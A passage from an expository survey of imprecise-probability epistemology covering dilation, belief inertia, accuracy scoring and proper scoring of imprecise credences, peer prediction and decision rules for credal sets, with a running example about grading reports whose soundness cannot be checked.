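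White objects to dilation partly because Mark knows the coin is fair, and the paint does not change that. It therefore seems strange that looking at the coin should make his credence in heads imprecise. But a known chance stops being a reliable guide once someone has evidence about the outcome. If Mark were certain of p, seeing "p" would make him certain of heads. If he had a precise credence of 0.9 in p, seeing "p" should raise his credence in heads to 0.9, and White would agree. The visible side is irrelevant to heads only for someone whose credence in p is exactly 1/2. Mark has no evidence about p, so calling the visible side irrelevant for him applies the principle of indifference, which his imprecise credence was meant to avoid.

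White's other objection uses van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Roughly, if you know what credence you will have after responding rationally to more evidence, you should have that credence now. Before the toss, Mark knows that his credence in heads will soon range from 0 to 1. By Reflection, it should range from 0 to 1 now, but everyone agrees that it should be 1/2.

### Are Mark's two possible future beliefs the same?

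Joyce replies that Mark does not know what he will believe. If the coin shows "p", the members of his set that gave p a high probability will give heads a high probability. If it shows "not p", those members will give heads a low probability, and the members that gave p a low probability will give heads a high one. Both outcomes lead to a range from 0 to 1 for heads, but Joyce calls the resulting beliefs complementary, not identical. Since Mark could end up with either belief, Reflection does not require him to adopt one now.

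Topey accepts that the two credal sets differ but doubts that the difference matters. Suppose Mark cannot remember who came to his party. His credence is 0.3 that Amanda was there, 0.7 that Becky was and 0.7 that Carl was. Jill promises to tell him tomorrow either that Amanda and Becky were both there or both absent, or that the same is true of Amanda and Carl. Either way, his credence that Amanda was there will then be 0.5. Topey thinks Mark should clearly move to 0.5 today, even though Jill's statement will determine whether he can infer Amanda's presence from Becky's or from Carl's. Topey concludes that a difference in how heads relates to p should not block Reflection either.

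Topey also argues that Joyce's reply commits him to something worse. Suppose Mark's attitude to heads depends on which side is showing. His attitude to heads is then the same as his attitude to whichever of p and "not p" he sees. The toss gives him no information about p, so he already had these attitudes to p and "not p" before it, and they must have differed. But Mark had the same evidence for each, which was none, and Topey finds it absurd that the same evidence should justify different credences. Joyce might answer that p and "not p" cannot both be true, but neither can heads and tails, and Mark obviously has the same credence in those.

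A defender of credal sets can reply that p and "not p" can have the same range without Mark being equally confident of them, as with blue and yellow in Ellsberg's urn. He is equally confident of heads and tails because every probability function in his set gives them the same probability. Someone who already accepts that suspending judgement differs from equal confidence will find nothing absurd in this, but someone who follows White on indifference will reject the reply.

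The argument from Reflection also depends on how the principle applies to a set. In the coin game, each member gives each side a probability of 1/2 of showing, and its expected future probability for heads is

½ × x + ½ × (1 − x) = ½,

which is its present one. Every member therefore satisfies Reflection, and only the range as a whole violates it. Eva and Stern note that there are several ways to extend Reflection to imprecise credences, and that only some of them conflict with dilation. Topey needs a version that treats the range as the credence. Someone who accepts that version must either give up imprecision about p or explain why p is a special case. Topey mentions a suggestion by Scott Sturgeon that indifference could sharpen a credence whose range is symmetrical around a single value. But that would remove the imprecision from many of the cases that motivated credal sets, including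 the coin with a black side and a grey side.

### When evidence can dilate a credence

Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, begin with a case they find much less puzzling. Somebody tosses a fair coin twice, arranging the second toss so that its result may depend on the first in some unknown way. Each toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but the probability that both do could be anything from 0, if the second always differs from the first, to 1/2, if it always matches. An agent who learns that the second toss landed heads should divide that probability by 1/2, so the agent's credence that the first landed heads now ranges from 0 to 1. The range would be the same if the second toss had landed tails.

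An untested grader's verdict can widen a credence, an effect called dilation. Suppose a researcher knows that exactly half the reports in a batch are sound, because someone deliberately spoiled the other half without keeping a list. A grader approves half the batch, and the researcher has no idea how approval relates to soundness. Before seeing the verdict on a particular report, the researcher's credence that it is sound is 1/2. After an approval, the credence ranges from 0 to 1, since the grader may approve exactly the sound reports or exactly the spoiled ones. A rejection has the same effect. If the researcher can assume that the grader does no worse than guessing, the range is 1/2 to 1 after an approval and 0 to 1/2 after a rejection. The verdict then gives some guidance, and the change no longer counts as dilation under Pedersen and Wheeler's definition, which requires the new range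 to extend beyond the old one at both ends.

In both examples, the members of the set disagree about how two things are related. Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved in 1993 that dilation requires this kind of disagreement. Suppose F belongs to a group of possible findings that dilates E. The members that give E its lowest probability after learning F must then treat E and F as negatively correlated, and those that give E its highest must treat them as positively correlated. If every member treats E and F as independent, F cannot dilate E. Pedersen and Wheeler extend these results to an exact condition for dilation that also covers members whose probabilities are only close to the lowest or highest.

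The coin game looks more mysterious because the toss has nothing to do with p. But Mark does not learn p. He learns that heads and p go together, and this finding is correlated with heads for every member whose probability for p is not 1/2. Pedersen and Wheeler think that much of the dispute comes from running together three relations that coincide for a single probability function but not for a set:

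| Relation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Epistemic irrelevance of F to E | Learning whether F is true leaves the lower and upper probabilities of E unchanged |
| Epistemic independence | E is irrelevant to F, and F is irrelevant to E |
| Complete stochastic independence | Every member of the set treats E and F as independent |

Complete stochastic independence implies epistemic independence, which implies irrelevance, but neither implication holds in reverse. With a credal set, F can be irrelevant to E while E is relevant to F.

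Pedersen and Wheeler use this asymmetry to argue that Joyce and White are each partly right. In their version, a second coin of unknown bias replaces p, and the agent hears only whether the two coins matched. They agree with Joyce that the announcement and the fair coin are not independent, and with White that the announcement can be irrelevant to how the fair coin landed, leaving the credence in heads at 1/2. Learning that the fair coin landed heads would still dilate the agent's credence that the coins matched.

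This probably does not settle the matter. If a probability function gives heads and a match 1/2 each, and gives heads 1/2 after a match, then it must also give a match 1/2 after heads. So no single set whose members conditionalize in the usual way can have both features, and Pedersen and Wheeler construct the joint probabilities differently for the two questions. They say they are less interested in defending this as the right model than in showing that one exists. They also show that an agent who keeps a credence of 1/2, and flips another fair coin to decide whether to bet on heads or tails, has an expected loss of zero whatever the second coin's bias. That makes it safe to ignore the announcement in such a bet, but White needs the stronger claim that the evidence supports a credence of 1/2.

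### Would another update rule help?

Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, explore two ways to avoid or reduce dilation. One is to change the updating rule, and the other is to allow only credal sets that cannot dilate. According to Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Bradley and Steele have mentioned a rule that discards any member of the set that gave the new evidence a probability below some threshold, then conditionalizes the remaining members as usual.

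This would not help Mark. Every member of his set gave a probability of exactly 1/2 to "p" landing face up, so the rule would discard all of them or none. Vallinder points out that the rule can leave an agent with an empty set, and that the result can depend on the order of the evidence. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.25, and a member gives one finding a probability of 0.5, another 0.2, and both together 0.16. If the agent learns the likelier finding first, the member's probability for the other rises to 0.32, so the member stays in the set. If the agent learns the less likely one first, the rule discards the member.

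Eva and Stern show that the difficulty also arises without credal sets. Without assuming that agents have numerical credences, precise or imprecise, they consider only comparisons such as "at least as confident of X as of Y". In their example, the agent is equally confident of heads and tails on one coin but suspends judgement between black and grey on a second. The agent then learns that the first coin landed heads if and only if the second landed black.

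Two further norms from their discussion explain why the agent loses an opinion. The first is that comparing X with Y after learning E gives the same result as comparing "E and X" with "E and Y" beforehand. Comparing heads with tails after the announcement therefore gives the same result as comparing "heads and black" with "tails and grey" before it. The second is that a comparison depends only on the cases in which exactly one of the two propositions is true. So an agent who was at least as confident of "heads and black" as of "tails and grey" would also have to be at least as confident of black as of tails, and of heads as of grey. Since the agent is equally confident of heads and tails, they would then have to be at least as confident of black as of grey, but they had suspended judgement about that. The same reasoning rules out the opposite comparison, so after the announcement the agent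 can no longer compare heads with tails.

The other possible announcement, that heads goes with grey, has the same effect. Replacing numbers with comparisons is therefore not enough to avoid dilation. Avoiding it requires rejecting one of these norms, or following White and refusing to distinguish suspended judgement about the second coin from equal confidence.

### Belief inertia

In the coin game, a credence widens when it seemingly should not. Belief inertia is the opposite failure, in which a very wide credal set does not narrow despite plentiful and clearly relevant evidence.

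Suppose somebody repeatedly tosses a coin of unknown bias and the agent sees every result. A convenient family of priors for this problem, called Beta priors, spreads credence over the coin's possible chances of heads. Two numbers describe each prior: its starting probability m for heads, and its strength λ, which measures how slowly it responds to evidence. After h heads in n tosses, its probability that the next toss will land heads is

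(λm + h) / (λ + n).

The prior's strength, λ, works like a number of imaginary earlier tosses. A prior with mean m = 0.5 and λ = 2 gives the next head a probability of 0.75 after eight heads in ten tosses. A prior with m = 0.99 and λ = 10 million still gives the next head a probability of about 0.98995 after 500 heads in a thousand tosses.

Each of these priors would approach the coin's true chance of heads if the tosses continued long enough. But if the credal set contains all of them, some will have hardly moved after any finite number of tosses, so the set's probabilities for heads on the next toss will still cover everything between 0 and 1, whatever the results. A thousand tosses, half of them heads, would convince almost anyone that the coin was close to fair, but this agent's credence would be as wide as it was at the start.

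Joyce accepts this result for a coin about which the agent knows nothing. In a passage that Vallinder quotes, he writes that "you cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance," because learning requires some prior view of how evidence should change one's beliefs. Joyce also mentions, without endorsing it, a way for people who do not share his view of evidence to avoid the result. They could exclude priors whose starting probability for heads is too close to 0 or 1, and priors that rule out a whole interval of possible chances.

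Vallinder proves that restricting only the priors' starting probabilities does not make learning possible. Suppose the set contains every Beta prior that starts between 0.1 and 0.9. Whatever the agent observes, every number in that range will still be the probability that some member gives to the next head, so the agent's range can widen but can never become narrower than 0.1 to 0.9. For instance, a prior that starts at 0.2 with a strength of a million reaches only about 0.201 after a thousand heads in a row. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio between λm and λ(1 − m), where λ is the strength and m is the starting probability. But λ cancels out of this ratio, so the limit again restricts only the starting probability and leaves the strength free.

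### Walley's limit on strength

Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, defends a remedy of Walley's that removes the stubborn priors. The set contains every starting probability between 0 and 1, but no prior may have a strength above some maximum L. After h heads in n tosses, the lower and upper probabilities of another head are

h / (n + L) and (h + L) / (n + L).

With a maximum strength of 2, eight heads in ten tosses give a range from 8/12 to 10/12, or 0.667 to 0.833.

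| Heads observed | Maximum strength 2 | Maximum strength 20 | No maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses yet | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 8 in 10 | 0.667 to 0.833 | 0.267 to 0.933 | 0 to 1 |
| 80 in 100 | 0.784 to 0.804 | 0.667 to 0.833 | 0 to 1 |
| 800 in 1,000 | 0.798 to 0.800 | 0.784 to 0.804 | 0 to 1 |

All three sets start with the widest possible credence in heads, so extreme starting probabilities are not what prevents learning. None of the sets represents complete ignorance, because every Beta prior treats the order of the tosses as irrelevant, which limits some other credences. For example, the probability that the next two tosses produce one head and one tail can never exceed 1/2. The set of all probability functions has no such limits. It includes functions that assign tails a probability near 1 after a head, and it allows no learning from tosses. Bradley thinks this is correct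 for someone who knows nothing about how one toss bears on another, since even an agent with precise credences would have no guidance about how to learn in that position.

The maximum strength is hard to justify. Bradley suggests that it expresses how much epistemic risk an agent is willing to take. Someone who insists that the lower probability of heads be at least 1/2 after ten heads in ten tosses has in effect chosen a maximum strength of 10. Someone more cautious can choose a higher maximum and learn more slowly. This is a reasonable way to choose, but it means that two people with the same evidence can end up with different ranges. It also brings back the problem of arbitrary edges, since the evidence gives no reason to choose 10 instead of 20. For the coin, at least, the choice matters less as the tosses continue.

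### How far inertia spreads

Vallinder argues that inertia affects far more than coins of unknown bias if a credal set must contain every function compatible with the evidence, as Joyce holds. An agent with no evidence yet may have to match their credences to any chances they come to know and defer to any experts they come to recognise. But these rules only constrain what the agent believes given a chance or an expert's opinion. They do not limit how probable the different chances are, so the agent's credence in any proposition that could be true or false ranges from 0 to 1.

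If an agent's credence starts out ranging from 0 to 1, evidence will rarely narrow it. The agent might work out a coin's chance of heads from its physical symmetry, but this requires knowing that the coin's size and the time of day make no difference. The agent's credence in that physical claim also ranges from 0 to 1. Deferring to an expert raises the same problem, because the agent must know that the person is an expert. Vallinder concludes that the agent will have the widest possible credence in everything that the evidence neither proves nor refutes. For example, Vallinder's friend Jakob loves spicy food and has eaten phaal, an extremely hot curry, a few times in the past year. A credence of 0.9 that Jakob will have phaal tonight is surely too high, and 0.001 is too low, but the agent could not rule out either value.

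The argument relies on a very permissive standard, close to what DiGiovanni's questioner called non-exclusion. As Vallinder says, it does not show that every credal set is inert. A precise Bayesian might also permit stubborn priors but would not require anyone to adopt one, and an agent with any single Beta prior eventually learns. Joyce's view requires the agent to include all the stubborn priors. Vallinder thinks the best responses are to let agents choose a narrower set, going modestly beyond the evidence, or to add weights. With weights, an agent who has seen 500 heads in a thousand tosses could be more confident that the probability of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52 than that it is above 0.6, even if the full range stayed the same.

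In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Moss (2020) proposes constraints on the credal set as a whole to address both inertia and violations of Reflection. These constraints suit the Reflection problem because each member of Mark's set satisfies the principle, but the whole set does not. Bradley describes the proposal as handling inertia by requiring rational agents to have sets that respond to evidence, which rules out maximally imprecise credences. He replies that some sets with the widest possible credence in heads, such as Walley's, do respond to evidence, and that a maximum prior strength is a condition each prior can meet or fail individually. Requiring the whole set to respond to evidence also leaves open which members to remove, since a maximum of 2 and a maximum of 20 would both satisfy the requirement.

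### Stubborn priors and missing labels

The range for the graded reports also fails to narrow, but because of missing observations rather than stubborn priors. Suppose the researcher applies Walley's set with a maximum strength of 2 to the share of sound reports, counting each sound report as a success. Nobody can tell which reports are sound, so after 10,000 reports the researcher has recorded no successes or failures. The number of observations in the formula is still zero, so the range is still 0 to 1. Counting 8,000 approvals as successes would give a range from 0.7998 to 0.8000, but for the approval rate rather than the share of sound reports.

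Lowering the maximum strength would not help with the reports, and neither would a threshold rule. Every Beta prior for the coin eventually moves towards the true chance of heads, and the set fails to narrow only because some priors take too long. But the likelihood for the reports is flat, so once the approval rate is known, further approvals do not change even the most flexible prior.

The researcher can still narrow the set by limiting the grader's possible error rates, but a mistaken limit would never show up in later verdicts. With the coin, someone who chose too low a maximum strength might be overconfident for a while, but further tosses would correct the error.

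The same difference determines whether dilation lasts. If whoever spoiled half the batch had kept a list, the researcher could compare it with a few hundred of the grader's verdicts and learn how often approved reports were sound. The next approval would then lead to a narrow range of probabilities. Without the list, every approval leads to a range from 0 to 1.

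## Can an imprecise credence be scored when the truth is never revealed?

A list of the spoiled reports would also let somebody score the researcher's credences by how far each was from the truth. Forecasters use such scores to encourage honest reporting, and philosophers use them to argue about which credences are rational, including whether imprecise ones ever are.

### The Brier score

The best-known score is the Brier score, which squares the distance between a forecast and the truth. A forecaster who gives a proposition the probability q incurs a loss of (1 − q)² if it is true and q² if it is false. If the forecaster's real credence is p, the expected loss from reporting q is

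p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster with credence 0.7 expects a loss of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, 0.25 from reporting 0.9 and 0.30 from reporting 1. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the honest report has a lower expected loss than any other, as it does here. If the loss were the distance itself rather than its square, the same forecaster would expect a loss of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 from reporting 1, and so would have a reason to exaggerate.

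A credence can be accurate or inaccurate even if nobody ever learns the truth, but calculating its score requires a label. A credence of 0.8 that a report is sound has a loss of 0.04 if the report is sound and 0.64 if it is not. One of those numbers is the actual loss, because the report is either sound or unsound, but for an ungradable report nobody can tell which.

Some comparisons of accuracy don't need a label either. Suppose a researcher has credence 0.8 that a report is sound and 0.4 that it is unsound. The two losses add up to 0.20 if the report is sound and 1.00 if it is unsound. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would have total losses of 0.18 and 0.98. The second pair is more accurate either way, so it dominates the first, and the researcher can work this out without learning whether the report is sound. Joyce and others use such arguments to show that credences should obey the laws of probability.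 Joyce also holds that every rule about responding to evidence must ultimately be justified by the pursuit of accuracy.

### Accuracy and the mystery coin

Joyce therefore needs a reason to think imprecise credences serve accuracy. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, argues that there isn't one. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. The view Schoenfield attacks requires the agent's credence in heads to cover that whole range.

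Under the Brier score, a precise credence of 1/2 in heads has a loss of 0.25 whether the coin lands heads or tails. If we also give a range of credences a numerical loss that is the same for heads and tails, that loss must be lower than, equal to, or higher than 0.25.

| Loss of the range | Comparison with a credence of 1/2 |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | The range is more accurate however the coin lands |
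| Exactly 0.25 | The two are equally accurate however the coin lands |
| Above 0.25 | The range is less accurate however the coin lands |

If the range's loss were below 0.25, a credence of 1/2 would look irrational even for a coin known to be fair, and if it were above 0.25, the range would look irrational. The remaining option is a loss of exactly 0.25, which ties the range with a credence of 1/2 and gives the agent no accuracy-based reason to adopt the range.

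Schoenfield's proof does not depend on the Brier score or on symmetry. Small changes in a precise credence make only small changes to its accuracy, so precise credences cover every level of accuracy from the worst to the best. Some precise credence therefore has the same accuracy as the range if the coin lands heads. The two must also be equally accurate if the coin lands tails, because otherwise one would dominate the other. Schoenfield assumes that no credal state that obeys the laws of probability is dominated. Defenders of imprecision have reason to agree, since they think each such state is the right response to some possible evidence.

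Even if a single number is the wrong way to measure the accuracy of a range, Schoenfield's second proof still applies, because it allows any kind of score that depends only on how confident the agent is in the true proposition and in the false one. A range centred on 1/2 then has the same score for heads as for tails, and so does a precise credence of 1/2. If the range were more accurate in one case, it would be more accurate in both and would dominate the precise credence. The range is therefore never more accurate. The two might not tie, because scores that are not numbers might be incomparable, but accuracy still cannot explain why the range should be required.

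The same proof works in reverse, so 1/2 is never more accurate than the range. Accuracy could then never require a credence of 1/2, even for a coin known to be fair. Schoenfield concludes that anyone who wants an accuracy-based rule for matching credences to known chances should deny that such ranges are permitted. This doesn't imply that everyone must have exact credences, since it may sometimes be indeterminate what an agent's credence should be.

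Berger and Das, in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, think this argument leaves gaps, partly because the first proof covers only a proposition and its negation, while people usually have opinions about much more. They prove, under further constraints on how to measure accuracy, that every imprecise state has an equally accurate precise counterpart and that precise states dominate many imprecise ones.

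Someone who thinks that credences should fit the evidence for its own sake can accept all these proofs and keep the range.

### The distance from a truth to a set

Carr asks in *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* what it would mean for a set of credences to be close to the truth. We could treat the set as being as accurate as its most accurate member, just as we measure the distance from a café to a park by the nearest part of the park. A range from 0 to 1 would then always be perfectly accurate, and agents who cared only about accuracy would adopt it for everything they were unsure of.

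Carr measures distance from the objective chance instead of from the truth. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Carr first rejects any set of credences that does worse than some other set when we judge both by their closest members. This leaves only sets that contain all three chances, because each of these has a member at zero distance whatever the chance is. Carr then compares the remaining sets by their farthest members, which eliminates those that extend below 0.2 or above 0.8. The result is a range from 0.2 to 0.8, as the chance-grounding thesis requires.

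The result depends on the order of the two steps. If we started with the farthest members, a precise credence of 1/2 would score better than the range, since it is never more than 0.3 from the chance, whereas the range has a member 0.6 away if the chance is 0.2 or 0.8. Carr needs the steps in their original order to get the chance-grounding thesis, and someone who did not already accept the thesis would have little reason to choose that order. Carr also doubts that rationality ever requires imprecise credences.

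Using chance does not make the graded reports easier to score. Each report already exists, so its present chance of being sound is 0 or 1. Carr allows chances at other times to count, but the chance that the AI system would write a sound report is as hard to check as the share of reports that are sound.

Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, urges researchers to find accuracy-based justifications for imprecise methods. According to Carr, Konek measures a set's inaccuracy by a weighted average of its best and worst members' losses. For a range from 0.2 to 0.8, those losses are 0.04 and 0.64 under the Brier score. If the best member's weight is 0.65, the average is 0.25, the same as the loss for a precise credence of 1/2. The range does better than 1/2 only if that weight is higher. The weight represents how much the agent values getting close to the truth compared with avoiding error. Carr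 objects that the width of a rational credence would then depend on the agent's values and not on the evidence about the chances.

*Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) later proposed scoring the bets that an agent judges desirable. The score averages two kinds of error, roughly accepting bad bets and failing to accept good ones. An agent with a very wide credal set makes few errors of the first kind and many of the second, so it can't get a perfect score just by suspending judgement.

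### Paying forecasters for honest ranges

If a range scores the same as a precise credence, a forecaster paid by the score also has no incentive to report the range honestly. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no real-valued scoring rule for imprecise forecasts can be strictly proper. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a generalised version of this result to argue that Joyce cannot both hold that accuracy makes credences rational and use credal sets.

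Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, attribute the difficulty of scoring imprecise forecasts to the forecaster's indecision. Different probability distributions in the credal set may give different reports the best expected score. If an honest report must have at least as good an expected score as every alternative under every distribution in the set, the score must be the same for all reports, so the forecaster has no reason to be honest.

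Their solution involves the person who will use the forecast. Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain ranges from 0.5 to 0.7. If the user always takes the midpoint, the forecaster can report exactly 0.6 and receive the same payment. But the user could instead wait for the report and then draw at random how much weight to give each end. If the draw is uniform and the payment follows the Brier score, errors of a and b in the two ends add

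(a² + ab + b²)/3

to the expected loss. This is zero only if both ends are honest. Reporting exactly 0.6 would cost the forecaster about 0.003. The method depends on forecasters applying the same random weights to their own credal sets when they compare reports, and someone who was more cautious might not do so.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keep the ordinary scoring rules and examine which forecasts an agent would accept. Suppose a credal set contains just two probabilities for an event, 0.2 and 0.6. If the agent accepts any forecast that is best under at least one member, the acceptable forecasts are 0.2 and 0.6, which recovers the set exactly. If the agent rejects a forecast only when another is better under every member, every forecast from 0.2 to 0.6 is acceptable. An agent who minimises the worst expected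 loss gives a single forecast, 0.5 under the Brier score but 0.577 under another strictly proper rule. The forecasts therefore reveal the credal set only to someone who knows which decision rule the agent uses.

These methods are not yet ready for practical use. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes the closest earlier work on scoring credal sets as mainly theoretical. Its own procedure for finding out how much imprecision users want has them compare the predictions of two image classifiers and shows them the correct answer for each image.

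All the methods that pay forecasters also need the outcome, and so do bets. Schervish and colleagues point out that a bookmaker who suspects a customer knows the answer can play safe by offering to buy a bet only at 0 and sell it only at 1, whatever the bookmaker believes. No customer knows the answer for the graded reports, but nobody could settle the bet either.

### White's many coins

In his many-coins argument, White tries to show by counting that imprecise credences can be wrong. Suppose Mark plays the coin game with a thousand fair coins and a thousand propositions about which he has no evidence. As before, once he sees which sides are showing, his credence that any particular coin landed heads ranges from 0 to 1. But removing the paint would almost certainly show that about half the coins landed heads. A credence of 1/2 in each would have matched the result, so the ranges look like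 a mistake.

The count does not refute the ranges, however. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts a series of interval forecasts as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. For Mark's forecasts, these sums are 0 and 1,000, so any number of heads would pass. Forecasts from 0 to 1 are uninformative, but the paper notes that they are always calibrated.

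White also points out that Mark did not need to remove the paint. He knew before looking that about half of a thousand fair coins would land heads, so he could have used that frequency all along. A defender of imprecision can reply that the overall frequency may not apply to the coins that show "p". If 900 of the propositions are true, about 500 coins will show "p", and about 450 of those will have landed heads, compared with only about 50 of the rest. There are still about 500 heads in total, but 1/2 would be a poor estimate for either group. White could answer that Mark has no more reason to expect true propositions than false ones, but this relies on the principle of indifference.

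The widest credal set remains hard to defend. Before Mark looks at the thousand painted coins, every member of the set assigns a probability above 99% to there being between 450 and 550 heads. Whatever sides then show, some member will have assigned a probability of 0.9 to every statement that is face up, so its expected number of heads is now 900. Mark would lose his near-certainty about the total just by looking. If each member instead assigns the same probability to all the propositions, and half the coins show "p", Mark still expects about 500 heads.

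White's point about prior knowledge would still hold if nobody could ever remove the paint, because it depends on the coins being fair. There is no similar source of knowledge about the graded reports. Nobody tossed fair coins to decide which would be sound, and there is no known frequency to make a wide range look needlessly imprecise.

### Calibration from questions that people can check

A researcher might estimate the missing frequency from reports that experts can grade. Suppose a forecaster gives many easy reports a 0.8 probability of being sound, and experts find that 80% of them are. Without labels for the reports that no expert can grade, trusting the same forecaster's 0.8 on them means assuming that reports given the same probability are sound equally often whether or not experts can grade them.

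This could fail if the forecaster was relying on good presentation, which may be a better sign of soundness in easy reports than in hard ones. Suppose only half of the hard reports given 0.8 are sound. The forecaster's average Brier loss would be 0.16 on the easy reports but

0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34

on the hard ones. Saying 0.5 every time would have given a loss of 0.25, so the forecaster with the good record would do worse than someone who always answered 0.5. The experts' checks would not reveal this, because they cover only reports on which the forecaster does well.

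The researcher could allow for such a failure by replacing 0.8 with a range, such as 0.5 to 0.9. But success on the easy reports does not determine how wide the range should be, and may even encourage the researcher to narrow it.

Bradley describes an example of this problem in a 2019 chapter on computer simulation. Frigg and colleagues built a model whose predictions differed from the real system by less than one part in a thousand after a single step. The system was chaotic, so small errors grew. About eight steps ahead, the model could make a variable seem overwhelmingly likely to be below 0.5 when it was overwhelmingly likely to be above it. An excellent record on one-step forecasts would not have protected against this mistake. In this example, someone could eventually discover the mistake by observing the later steps.

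### Rewards for predicting other people's answers

Peer prediction replaces the label with another person's answer. In Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's 2005 version, the organiser uses each grader's verdict to forecast a second grader's verdict, then pays the first grader according to the forecast's accuracy. The organiser needs to know how the graders' verdicts are related.

Two of the strict graders from earlier each approve 90% of sound reports and 10% of unsound ones, and 87.5% of reports are sound. The probability that one grader approves a report is 0.8875 if the other approved it and 0.45 if the other rejected it. A grader who thinks a report is sound expects a Brier loss of about 0.10 from approving it and 0.29 from rejecting it, so honesty is the better choice as long as the other grader is honest too.

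Without a label, the scoring assumes that graders' verdicts are related because the graders respond to soundness. But if the same polished reports mislead every ordinary grader, as in the earlier example of shared errors, the verdicts and payments can follow exactly the same pattern as if the graders were responding to soundness. A grader who sees that a polished report is unsound, and knows that the other grader will approve it with probability 0.9, has an expected loss of about 0.09 from approving it and 0.29 from honestly rejecting it. The only grader who knows the report is unsound therefore has a strong incentive to approve it.

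Graders can also exploit the basic method by approving everything. Each would then have a loss of about 0.013 per report, compared with an average of 0.13 if all were honest. Later versions reduce this incentive by comparing agreement on the same report with agreement on different ones. They still reward shared mistakes, because graders who judge by presentation agree more often on the same report than on different ones.

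The economist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than people predicted. For example, many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 65% of respondents say it is, but the average prediction was that 80% would. "No" then has a share of 35% against a prediction of 20%, so its score is ln(0.35/0.20), or about 0.56. The score for "yes" is about −0.21. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also tend to know that others get it wrong, so their predictions help to bring the predicted share of "no" below its actual share.

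This method can therefore sometimes overcome a majority's mistake. It assumes that respondents start from the same prior and treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. To identify the truth as well as encourage honesty, it also needs some answers to reflect knowledge that the majority lacks. If the same polished reports mislead every grader, nobody has that knowledge, and the answers, predictions and scores will be the same as if the reports were sound.

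## How should an agent choose when its probabilities disagree?

Nobody can score credences about the graded reports, but whoever holds the reports still has to release them or withhold them. Suppose that releasing a sound report gains 1, releasing an unsound one loses 4, and withholding a report yields 0. If θ is the expected share of sound reports, the expected value of releasing one is

θ − 4(1 − θ) = 5θ − 4,

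which is positive when θ is above 0.8. An organisation with a precise credence can compare its expected share with 0.8 and act. An organisation whose expected share runs from 0.75 to 0.875, because the grader may approve anything from 10% to 50% of unsound reports, gets an expected value anywhere from −0.25 to 0.375. Releasing more reports does not average this out. For a thousand reports, the total runs from −250 to 375, because all of them depend on the same unknown share.

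### Rules for a divided credal set

Under the worst-case rule, an agent chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the credal set is highest. The lowest expected value for release is −0.25, so the organisation withholds. Maximality rules out an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every member of the set. Release is better under some members and withholding under others, so maximality allows either. E-admissibility, the core of Levi's decision rule, allows any option that is best under at least one member, so it also allows either.

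Maximality and E-admissibility can differ when there are more than two options. Suppose the organisation could also send the reports to a small group of readers, which would halve both the gain and the loss but cost 0.05 per report to arrange. The expected value of this limited release runs from −0.175 to 0.1375. It is never the best option, since full release beats it when the expected share is above 0.78 and withholding beats it when the share is below 0.82. E-admissibility therefore excludes limited release, but maximality permits it because neither full release nor withholding is better under every member.

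| Rule | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | Withholding |
| Best-case rule (highest possible expected value) | Full release |
| Weighted average of best and worst cases | Full release if the best case has a weight above 0.4, withholding if below |
| Midpoint of the expected shares | Full release |
| E-admissibility | Full release or withholding |
| Maximality | Full release, limited release or withholding |

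Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* ranks such rules by strictness. Maximality permits everything that the worst-case rule or E-admissibility permits, but those two rules can conflict. Suppose an agent's credence in some proposition runs from 0 to 1, and the agent can have $40, a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, or a ticket worth $100 if it is false. The worst-case rule selects the $40, but E-admissibility excludes it because, under each member of the set, at least one ticket has an expected value of $50 or more. The most lenient rule in the ranking is interval dominance, which excludes an option only if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. This rule would let the organisation release the reports and throw away 0.05 for each one. The expected value of that option would run from −0.30 to 0.325, which overlaps with the range for ordinary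 release, even though the option is worse under every member.

The weighted average is known as Hurwicz's criterion. If the best case has weight α, release is worth 0.375α − 0.25(1 − α), which is positive when α is above 0.4. The weight measures the agent's optimism, so it cannot be determined from the evidence. The threshold for α depends on the width of the set. If the expected share could be anything from 0 to 0.889, α would have to be above 0.9 for release to have positive value.

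Using the midpoint is still somewhat arbitrary, because the decision can depend on which quantity is averaged. The midpoint share is 0.8125, which makes release worth 0.0625. The midpoint of the false-approval rates is 0.3, which corresponds to a share of 0.833. Both midpoints favour release here, but if the loss from an unsound release were 4.75 instead of 4, the first would favour withholding and the second would favour release.

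Elga also objects that if the evidence about a proposition is too poor to justify a credence of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how it could justify valuing a $100 ticket on it at exactly $45. Citing an example of Moss's, Elga (2012) acknowledges in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the midpoint rule does not even make an agent bet like someone with precise credences. This can happen to the football fan from earlier, whose midpoints for a win, a draw and a loss are 5/12, 3/8 and 1/6, which add up to 23/24. If the fan priced tickets separately at these midpoints, they might sell one on each result for a total of 23/24 and then have to pay out 1.

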